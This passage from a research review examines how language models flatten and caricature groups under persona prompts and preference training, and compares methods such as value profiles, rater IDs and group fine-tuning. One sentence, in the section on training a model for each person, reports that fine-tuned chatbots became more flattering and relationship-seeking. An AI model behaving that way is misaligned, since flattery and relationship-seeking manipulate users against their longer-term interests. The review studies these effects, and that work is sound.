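The same experiment also found flattening, with all four models giving less varied answers than group members did on nearly every measure. Asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned people ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant said they were transmasculine and used both "he" and "they". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three points of the five-point answer scale across 100 answers.

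The scoring could explain part of that last result, because people placed their own answers on the scale, whereas GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers after seeing examples for points 1, 3 and 5 only. But GPT-3.5 scored the other two models in the same way, and the GPT models still stood out for how little their answers varied. Making GPT-4's output more random did not solve the problem, because on three of the four measures it began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

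Wang and colleagues blame the way language models learn to predict text. The penalty works as it does for reward models, but applies to the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next, and they argue that this rewards likely answers at the expense of rare ones. For this kind of training on its own, the argument is wrong. Suppose 80% of a group's answers are A and 20% are B. A model that gives A a probability of 80% has an average penalty of

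$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

A model that raises the probability of A to 99% is penalized slightly less when the answer is A but much more when it is B, so its average penalty rises to 0.93. The model that reproduces the real split has the lowest average penalty.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a general version of this. They measure variety by the chance that two separate answers to the same question are identical. This chance is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ for the real group and 0.98 for the overconfident model. They show that as a model's average penalty approaches the lowest possible value, its chance of identical answers must approach the real group's.

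They also tried it on four small instruction-tuned models and three surveys, including the World Values Survey. Before further training, three of the four models gave identical answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did (medians across questions). After enough training on people's survey answers, all four were close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started with too little variety and others with too much, and further training brought both closer to the variety in people's solutions.

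Learning to predict text therefore doesn't have to flatten groups. But a model can only reproduce the variety in its training text, and web text is not a representative sample of people's views. If a fifth of a group holds some view but rarely writes about it under the group's name, a model could predict the web perfectly and still leave that fifth out. Pretraining may flatten groups because of what people choose to write down, even though the penalty itself is fair to minorities.

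### What training on preferences removes

Training on human preferences inherently tends to favor majorities. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that models lose variety at this stage, after they have learned to match their training text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out how large the effect can be.

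Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A and 20% prefer response B. A reward model that fits these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a score $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher than B, which records the split accurately. Developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The best chatbot under these rules has

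$$\text{odds of A} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model has no preference and $\beta$ is 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the raters. But developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to 1, so the chatbot gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time. Real training may stop well before it reaches this optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

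Setting $\beta$ to 1 wouldn't fully solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the starting model's preferences remain in the result. If that model favored A by 9 to 1, the final odds would be 36 to 1, or about 97%, although only 80% of raters preferred A.

In this example, the reward model still reflects the disagreement, but the chatbot no longer does. Developers who use a chatbot as a judge therefore face a problem that a reward model doesn't necessarily have. This loss of disagreement may be why instruction-tuned judges put nearly all their probability on one or two ratings.

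The same sharpening could exaggerate differences between groups. If 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer A, raising the odds to the tenth power changes these shares to 69% and 31%, which widens the gap from 4 points to 38. This would happen only if tuning sharpened a model's answers separately for each persona. Nobody designs tuning to do that, but a general tendency to choose the likelier answer would have a similar effect. Sharpening fits one result for offensive comments, where tuned judges exaggerated the gap between Black and White raters and base judges got it nearly right. It can't explain why the label "woman" produced a difference that real raters don't show, because sharpening two identical distributions leaves them identical.

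### When a label overrides the rest of the prompt

Many people hold views that are unusual for their group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most closely associated with the other side. A model that ties each group to a fixed set of views should have trouble representing such people, even when the prompt states what they think.

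Liu and colleagues built personas from a group label and a stance taken from Pew polls. Some combinations were common, such as a liberal who favors a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and others were unusual, such as a conservative who favors it. They asked seven models to write statements that each persona would agree with. GPT-4 then classified each statement as supporting the persona's stance or the opposite one, and its classifications closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The table shows how often the models' statements supported the persona's stance.

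| Topic | Stance without a label | Common combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Across the three topics, the models succeeded on average 9.7 percentage points less often with unusual combinations than with common ones. A label that fitted the stance hardly changed the results, but one that did not fit made the models more likely to contradict the prompt. For example, a statement for the pro-citizenship conservative stressed the importance of enforcing immigration laws.

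The models' own opinions don't explain this. Liu and colleagues recorded the stance each model chose when answering the survey question without a persona, and the model was easier to steer toward that stance only 51.5% of the time. The loss was greater for stances on which the two real groups disagree more, as Bordalo and colleagues' theory would predict, since those views best distinguish the groups.

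Liu and colleagues also report that tuning with human feedback reduced the variety of the statements by up to 58.2%. That figure probably reflects GPT-3.5, whose statements were by far the least varied, and they had no version of GPT-3.5 without such tuning to compare it with. The Tulu models allow a fairer comparison because they all start from Llama 2. At each size, one version learned from example responses and the other went through direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on choices between responses without a separate reward model.

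| Model size | Trained on | Loss with unusual combinations | Variety of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Example responses | 14.7 points | 0.522 |
| 7 billion parameters | Preferences | 15.1 points | 0.431 |
| 70 billion parameters | Example responses | 6.6 points | 0.535 |
| 70 billion parameters | Preferences | 6.1 points | 0.478 |

The last column is the average difference in meaning between two statements written for the same persona. Preference training reduced it by 17% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger one. In Meta's own chat versions of Llama 2, which it tuned with human feedback, the difference was 32% and 22% lower than in the versions trained on examples, but the chat versions were also trained on different data.

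Preference training barely changed the loss with unusual combinations. In these models, then, it made what a persona said less varied without strengthening the existing tendency toward the stereotype. The source of that tendency is less clear, because even the versions trained on examples were no longer base models. Model size mattered more than the type of tuning, and the larger Tulu models lost less than half as much as the smaller ones. Preference training also made models better at expressing the stated view, especially views associated with liberals and women, so a developer who measured only this would have seen an improvement.

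Liu and colleagues found less exaggeration for unusual personas (0.114) than for common ones (0.146), using a version of Cheng and colleagues' caricature measure. But they scored only the statements that took the right stance, which left out those in which the model had fallen back on the stereotype.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

A reward model begins as a language model, so it could begin with that model's stereotypes. Most of the direct evidence concerns values in general. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love"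 highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The new study used 54 versions of such questions and lists of words that psychologists associate with either "agency" (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") or "communion" (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The word probabilities of the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern, as did those of their base models.

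Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, with identical settings and data for Llama and Gemma. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during the first few thousand steps, but it persisted when they used about 77,000 preference pairs. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset largely removed it. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and a pair of models from another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000. That team had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

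This shows that associations from pretraining can survive preference training, but not that stereotypes do, since the questions mentioned no groups and the answers were single words. Kumar and colleagues' work on identity sentences suggests the opposite, because their reward models started with different preferences and became more alike during training. The two findings are compatible if preference training overwrites only the associations that the preference data covers. Ordinary preference data rarely reveals which group a rater belongs to, so it would do little to correct a model's assumptions about what, for example, women over 65 like. A reward model could keep those assumptions from its base model even after extensive training, although it might not use them when scoring responses, given how inconsistently Elle's models responded to personas.

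### How a political label rearranges associations

A short persona prompt can change much more inside a model than its answer to one question. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight instruction-tuned models to respond either as "an American liberal Democrat" or as "an American conservative Republican". They recorded the numbers each model computed internally as it processed more than 9,000 common words. They also built 33 scales from pairs of opposites, such as good–bad, soft–hard and collective–individual, and measured where each word fell on them.

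In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale had almost no relationship to its position on the good–bad scale (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, liberal words tended to be on the good side (a correlation of 0.75), as conservative words did with the conservative persona (0.79). The personas also changed how the collective–individual, soft–hard and feminine–masculine scales related to the others. These changes affected the model's answers. When the researchers pushed the model's activity toward one end of a scale, the side effects on its word ratings matched the associations of the persona it was using better than those of the opposite persona.

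To see whether the changes resembled anything outside the models, Kozlowski and colleagues trained two much simpler word models, one on liberal text and one on conservative text, with about 69 million tokens each. For each of the 528 pairs of scales, they compared how much the relationship between the two scales differed between liberal and conservative text with how much it differed between the two personas. The correlation averaged 0.64 across the eight models. The eight models' results correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.84.

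The label therefore brings in real partisan content, and it does so similarly in models from different companies. But this isn't evidence that the personas portray partisans accurately, because the comparison text came from news outlets such as HuffPost and Breitbart, political podcasts and campaign emails. Journalists, podcast hosts and fundraisers produced this text, often to persuade people or ask them for money, and most Democrats and Republicans never write or say anything like it.

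A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. If a model tripled every difference between liberals and conservatives, its correlation with the text would stay the same, so we can't tell from the 0.64 whether the model exaggerates the differences or gets their size right. The correlation can't measure disagreement within either group, because each group has only one set of associations.

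These results also complicate the idea that labels mainly bring in outsiders' views. People who write about politics often say which side they are on, so a model has plenty of text by self-described liberals and conservatives. But the people who write the most are not typical of their side, so a model could learn a caricature of Republicans entirely from text by Republicans. This may be one reason the evidence for exaggeration is clearest for political labels, though nobody has tested this by comparing personas with both partisan media and ordinary partisans on the same questions.

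### How far does the comparison with people go?

Like a person imagining a stranger's viewpoint, a model given only a group label has no new information from the group, so it falls back on a default. It either gives the answer it would have given anyway, as when a reward model's scores barely change when a label is added, or draws on whatever it associates with the label.

A student who imagines being 80 has no experience of old age, but a model has learned from memoirs, letters and forum posts by people in their eighties. So a person's mistakes tend to come from missing knowledge, while a model may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Some GPT models could estimate how many women would find a comment toxic about as accurately as a small sample of women could, which suggests that ignorance alone doesn't explain their mistakes. Models also don't simply copy people's stereotypes. *Quantifying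 Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared five open models with 193 people on stereotypes of 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities, and found systematic mismatches.

Models also have no personal stake in the answer. People strongly committed to their own group can judge another group more harshly after taking its perspective, but a model has no group to defend. Tuning may make its responses more cautious for certain labels, a little like the students who took care not to stereotype a young Black man. But the students were worried about how they would appear, while the model has only learned which responses score well.

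The tasks also differ. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes perspective-taking, which means imagining what another person is thinking, from personas, which speak in the first person. The human experiments closest to persona prompting are therefore those on portraying another race and on people's own behavior, and their results were less encouraging than those of the experiments on judging others.

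A hundred answers from one model all come from the same set of associations, whereas a hundred outsiders imitating a group would each have a somewhat different idea of it, and some of those ideas would be unusual. We can therefore explain flattening without a counterpart in human psychology.

For these reasons, the human research doesn't explain why models caricature groups. The best-supported explanation for reduced stereotyping in people is that they see more of themselves in the other person, and there is no evidence of anything similar in a model. People and models may well make the same mistake for different reasons. The human experiments are still a source of well-designed tests, which are much cheaper to run on models than on students.

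One test would copy the experiment in which people read stereotypical words before imagining an ambiguous old man. A researcher could put a few such words in an unrelated passage before the persona prompt and measure whether the steered answers moved further from the real group's answers. Another test would keep the label fixed and vary how typical the described person seems, since people stereotyped typical targets more. Each version would need to be compared with answers from real people who fit the description, because a more typical person may really hold more typical views.

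A third test would compare a model's answers when told to play a person over 65 with its predictions of how people over 65 would answer, and do the same for younger groups. If the role-played answers differed more between age groups than the predictions did, and the predicted differences were closer to the real ones, the instruction to play a role would be part of the problem, whatever text the model had learned from.

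## What works better than a bare group label?

Information about what people actually think usually helps a model more than a better label does, and the most useful kind seems to be people's own past judgments on similar questions. Rewording a label can make a model's writing less stereotyped, but it adds no information about the group. A longer description of a person adds facts, but most of them have little to do with the question. People also became more accurate about others by asking them, but not by imagining their viewpoint.

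### Changing the wording

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of persona prompt, combining three ways of giving the model a role with three ways of indicating the group. Each prompt gave the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through an interview in which the model's character had already stated her race and gender. It indicated the group with an ordinary phrase, a category and value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

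Lutz and colleagues had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups. They then counted "marked words", which a model used significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). These words included "resilience" for Black women and "faith" for Middle Eastern men. Names and the interview form both produced fewer marked words in all five models and made the counts more even across groups. In Gemma 27B, a name reduced the standard deviation of the counts between groups by 11.4 words and the interview form by 10.0. In OLMo 7B, which stereotyped least, the reductions were 3.5 and 2.6.

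Some of the improvements were large. Given prompts like "Think of a Hispanic woman", one model wrote almost 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. When the prompt used a name or an interview format instead, it wrote all of them in English. The interview format did not fix this in every model.

The word counts use no data from real people. Lutz and colleagues assume that self-descriptions shouldn't differ much by race or gender, so a model would score very well even if its output didn't reflect that "Ms. Hernandez" was meant to be Hispanic. Names can also suggest the wrong background. The models sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one described a history enthusiast from Paris.

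Survey questions are a better test because a model's answers can be compared with those of real groups. Lutz and colleagues used 100 questions from OpinionQA and measured the average distance between the two sets of answers. Random answers scored 0.25. With an ordinary label, the interview form reduced OLMo 7B's distance from 0.14 to 0.12. With a name, the distance was 0.14 in all three forms, so the names that made the models' prose less stereotyped did not bring this model's answers closer to those of real groups.

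Wording also made little difference for Llama 70B and Gemma 27B, which hardly spread probability across the answer options and did worse than random answers. Llama gave one option a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases, although it was often right about which opinion was the most common.

Asking a model to think of someone instead of being someone did not significantly change the differences between groups in marked words, and it did not improve OLMo's survey answers. This is only weak evidence that role-play isn't the cause of caricature, because "Think of a Hispanic woman" still has the model imagine one person rather than estimate how answers would vary among Hispanic women.

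The interview form costs nothing to try, but similar prompts did not reliably help Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned judges or Elle's reward models.

### Do longer descriptions help?

Many researchers have tried to improve on a group label by telling the model more about the person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this on four public datasets in which language models had predicted real people's answers. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. If the average is 60 on a 0-to-100 scale and one woman answers 75, her deviation is +15. A model that predicts 60 for everyone may have a small average error, but its prediction contains no information about her.

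That simple prediction, the average of other people's answers, was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Ahn and colleagues squared the correlation between the predicted and real deviations to isolate what the models had picked up about individuals. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 on 133 questions.

| Description of the person | Variation in deviations explained |
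|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Demographic traits | 2.19% |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |

The full record covered psychological measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. Using it doubled the figure, but over 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

No model could reach 100%, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In another dataset, participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and 61.2% of the variation in their deviations persisted. The language model explained only 5.3%. Most of what persisted was specific to the question. One person may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a general description of that person is unlikely to reveal either. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of these stable, question-specific differences, compared with about 10% for the model.

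The model did much better on politics, recovering about a quarter of the question-specific differences on ten questions about support for policies but less than 1% on 29 other questions. This fits Hu and Collier's finding that personas help mainly where people's traits predict their answers. The model also left some of the available information unused. A regression given the same survey records and other people's answers to each question explained 9.0% of the variation, compared with 4.4% for the model.

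More detailed personas can even make predictions worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) predicted people's behavior in marketing tasks with 61.8% accuracy using personas that gave only an age and gender, but with 50.7% accuracy using customer profiles written by experts. The profiles contained different information as well as more of it, so their length may not explain the lower accuracy.

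Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that adding traits to personas made the models' internal representations of them more alike. In one model, the average distance between two personas' representations fell by about 60%. This may be an improvement, since a model that exaggerates the differences between groups ought to bring its personas closer together. But the remaining differences often didn't match those between real groups. When GPT-4o rated websites, pairs of groups that disagreed more in real life tended to disagree less in its answers.

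Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses for PRISM two years earlier. The participants talked to four chatbots and judged them without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment, role-playing each participant from their profile. It recovered the broad ranking of the four chatbots, but its predictions agreed with individuals' judgments far less than those individuals agreed with themselves. The simulated people were also much more alike than the real ones.

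### Telling the model what people value

A person's values relate more closely to the judgments a preference model has to make than their age or job does. In Ghate and colleagues' EVALUESTEER test, each user profile combined values from the World Values Survey with a preferred style, such as short and warm. Four judge models and two reward models chose between two responses, one of which fitted the user better.

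The best model was right just under 75% of the time with the full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style. Accuracy rose above 99% with only the statements relevant to the choice.

The test's design partly explains the 99% figure. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when it saw just the relevant statements, so other strong models were likely to succeed under the same conditions. The drop to 75% is more informative, because the full profile still contained everything the model needed. A developer who knows which values bear on a question should therefore leave the rest out, although choosing the relevant values for thousands of different questions would be difficult.

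When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models favored style by about 33 percentage points unless the prompt told them which mattered more. They still favored style when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style. A model steered this way could give a religious user a response that has the right tone but dismisses religion.

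GPT-4o wrote the responses to fit or conflict with each profile, and nobody with those values chose between them. The test therefore measures whether models can follow stated values, but not whether people who hold those values would like the chosen response.

If a developer already knows what people think, it may be better to state those views in the prompt and leave out the group label. The models Liu and colleagues tested contradicted a stated view more often when the prompt also named a group that usually holds the opposite view.

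### Working out values from past ratings

Developers can estimate people's values from their past ratings instead of asking them to describe those values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. They trained a second model to predict ratings from such profiles, then tested it on people whose ratings it had not seen in training.

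In tests on four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, a person's past ratings reduced prediction loss the most. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit in a form that people can read and correct. Demographic traits helped very little, except on the political survey, where they were more useful than the profiles.

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort people into new groups. On toxicity, two groups captured 60% of the usable information about individual raters. One group was highly tolerant of offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it. When the researchers divided the raters into four groups, each had a similar demographic mix. On political questions, however, the groups largely separated liberals from conservatives. For some judgments, the groups that matter may not be demographic ones, and even a perfectly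 accurate "woman" persona would miss most of the disagreement.

The second model's probabilities were also well calibrated: when it gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was correct about 70% of the time. Suchecki and Florès found that models without such training greatly exaggerated how far people's values determine their opinions. Training on real ratings may teach a model how much weight to give values. The evidence is weaker for chatbot responses, because the dataset for that task had only about 8,000 ratings and the results were noisy.

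### Learning each rater's habits

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) left out the description and let a model learn directly from each person's judgments. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,614 people's ratings of qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. One version was given only the text, while others were also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number. A number such as 72 means nothing to the model at first, but during training the model can learn that rater 72 is, for example, hard to offend.

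When the model predicted how raters from its training data would judge new texts, demographic traits improved its accuracy, but rater ID numbers improved it much more. Adding the traits to the ID made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, neither the traits nor the ID helped.

The traits had worked mainly as a substitute for the ID. Most of the improvement came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test, such as the only Black man in his sixties with a college degree, because the model could recognize them from those traits. It improved little, if at all, for people with common combinations. A developer who tests a model only on raters it has already seen could therefore conclude that it has learned how groups differ when it has memorized individuals.

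Past choices help less when a model has only a few of them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on pairs of chatbot responses that PRISM users had compared. The table shows how often two Llama judges chose the response the user preferred.

| Information about the user | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
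|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic traits | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Persona written from past choices | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 54.9% | 57.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so only the larger judge's improvement with examples is clear. The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five model judges had disagreed strongly. Even so, the order matches the result of the value-profile study, in which examples of past ratings also contained more information than a description based on them.

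### Training on what a group writes

Fine-tuning can put information about a group into the model itself. Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a fine-tuned model that learned from posts on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. OpinionGPT adds a separate set of parameters for each group to Phi-3, a small model. Fine-tuning improved the match for all ten groups, while persona prompts improved it for every group except liberals, and usually by less.

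The variety of answers within groups was already too low, and persona prompts reduced it further. Fine-tuning increased it, often beyond the real level of disagreement within a group.

Both methods largely missed the links between answers to different questions. The table shows the correlation between each model's pattern of links and the human pattern. The last column shows the same correlation between two random halves of the human data.

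| Links between | Persona prompts | Fine-tuning on group text | Two halves of the human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.999 |
| Broad topics | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.997 |

Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained parts may have drifted apart, whereas all the persona prompts used the same model.

OpinionGPT learned from Reddit posts rather than survey answers, so its gains carried over to a new kind of question. But the fit was poorer for old people and people from the Middle East, perhaps because Reddit users are mostly young and write mostly in English.

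### Training on a group's feedback

Developers can also train models on a group's own ratings of chatbot responses. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's choices, then trains it further on a minority group's choices to produce a reward model for that group.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, then fine-tuned separate chatbots on different groups' feedback to test how much it changed them. Chatbots trained on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. The difference between chatbots trained on White and Black participants' feedback was 4.7 points. Chatbots trained on women's feedback did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained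 on men's.

These results show that group feedback changes a chatbot's behavior, but not that each group would prefer its own version, because GPT-4o mini scored the responses. The differences may also reflect how strict the raters were. Liberal and White participants had rated the original responses as less emotionally aware, so their feedback may have pushed the chatbots harder toward emotional awareness. Agreement within the groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so a single chatbot for each group would still override the judgments of many members.

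Ali and colleagues also found that training on every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating alone. Keeping a record of raters' disagreements can therefore matter as much as recruiting the right group.

### Is it worth training a model for each person?

Models trained for individuals have so far done little better than models trained on a broad mix of people, and sometimes worse. Ryan and colleagues tested three methods that learn from many users and then adapt a reward model to each one. With Llama 8B, these methods chose the user's preferred response 54% to 58% of the time. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63% on PRISM users for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model of the same size. A typical user supplies only 5 to 15 comparisons, which may be too few to separate personal taste from chance.

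Kirk and colleagues' experiment with real users supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned one chatbot on the pooled PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings with a learned representation of each user. People preferred both fine-tuned chatbots to a generic one and to one that had a description of them in its prompt. The chatbot with user representations was only marginally better than the pooled one. Participants had given their ratings two years earlier, so changes in their tastes may have hidden some of the benefit of personalization. Fine-tuning also made the chatbots more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, traits that people rewarded in short conversations but might come to regret.

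The pooled chatbot's success doesn't show that it served every group. PRISM's participants are diverse but disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, and a model can do well on average by learning what most participants like.

A conversation may reveal more about a person than a handful of comparisons. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model asked people to critique examples of behavior, suggested possible reasons for their judgments, and let them correct its suggestions. A model judge then used the whole conversation to assess new examples. It was 9% to 12% more accurate than similar judges without the reflective conversation. This method is the closest equivalent to perspective-getting, but the study had only 30 participants, who judged simulated farm workers and self-driving cars instead of chatbot responses.

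### What does each method need, and how far does it carry over?

| Method | Data needed from people | New questions | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview wording or names | None | Yes, but with small gains | Yes |
| Long persona | Up to several hundred survey answers each | Mainly on related topics | After the same survey |
| Stated values | A survey of values | Where the values are relevant | After the same survey |
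| Past ratings or value profile | A few ratings each, plus many from other people for training | Within the same task | After a few ratings |
| Rater ID | About 40 to 350 ratings each | Within the same task | No |
| Fine-tuning on group text | A large collection of members' writing | Yes, but without the links between answers | As group members only |
| Fine-tuning on pooled feedback | Thousands of ratings | New conversations | Not tested on newcomers in PRISM-X |

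The limit to the same task matters because a person's ratings of offensive comments may be of little help in predicting which chatbot responses they prefer. Similarly, Eyal and colleagues found that asking a partner about half of a set of unrelated statements did not help people predict that partner's views on the other half.

In one analysis, Ahn and colleagues compared the original GPT-4.1 with a version that another team had fine-tuned on participants' answers to earlier surveys and used to predict the same people's answers in new studies. The fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as the original did.

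### Success with individuals and success with groups

The same fine-tuning also raised the spread of the model's predicted answers from 63% to 93% of the spread in real people's answers. The model's answers looked more like those of a real population, even though they matched the individual members less well.

Suppose 60% of a group prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A model that predicts A for everyone is right about 60% of individuals but represents the group as unanimous. A model that predicts A for a random 60% of members and B for the rest reproduces the group's split exactly, but is right about only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of individuals. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on individuals would pick the first model, which hides the disagreement within the group.

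A model with real information about individuals can predict both their answers and the group's answer distribution. Averaging accurate predictions for a representative sample of members gives that distribution without a group label. Orlikowski and colleagues' models came closer to the real spread of ratings when they had rater IDs, especially for texts on which people disagreed. Sorensen and colleagues simulated 100 raters from their value profiles to predict which new items people would disagree about. The predictions were better than chance on two of three datasets but explained less than a fifth of the variation.

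For a single question, asking members of the group is usually better than predicting their answers. A random sample of 50 members gives the share who prefer A with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 400 reduces it to about 5. A preference model has to score far more responses than any group could rate, so its developers have to rely partly on prediction. They can still collect enough real ratings to train the model and find where its predictions are wrong.
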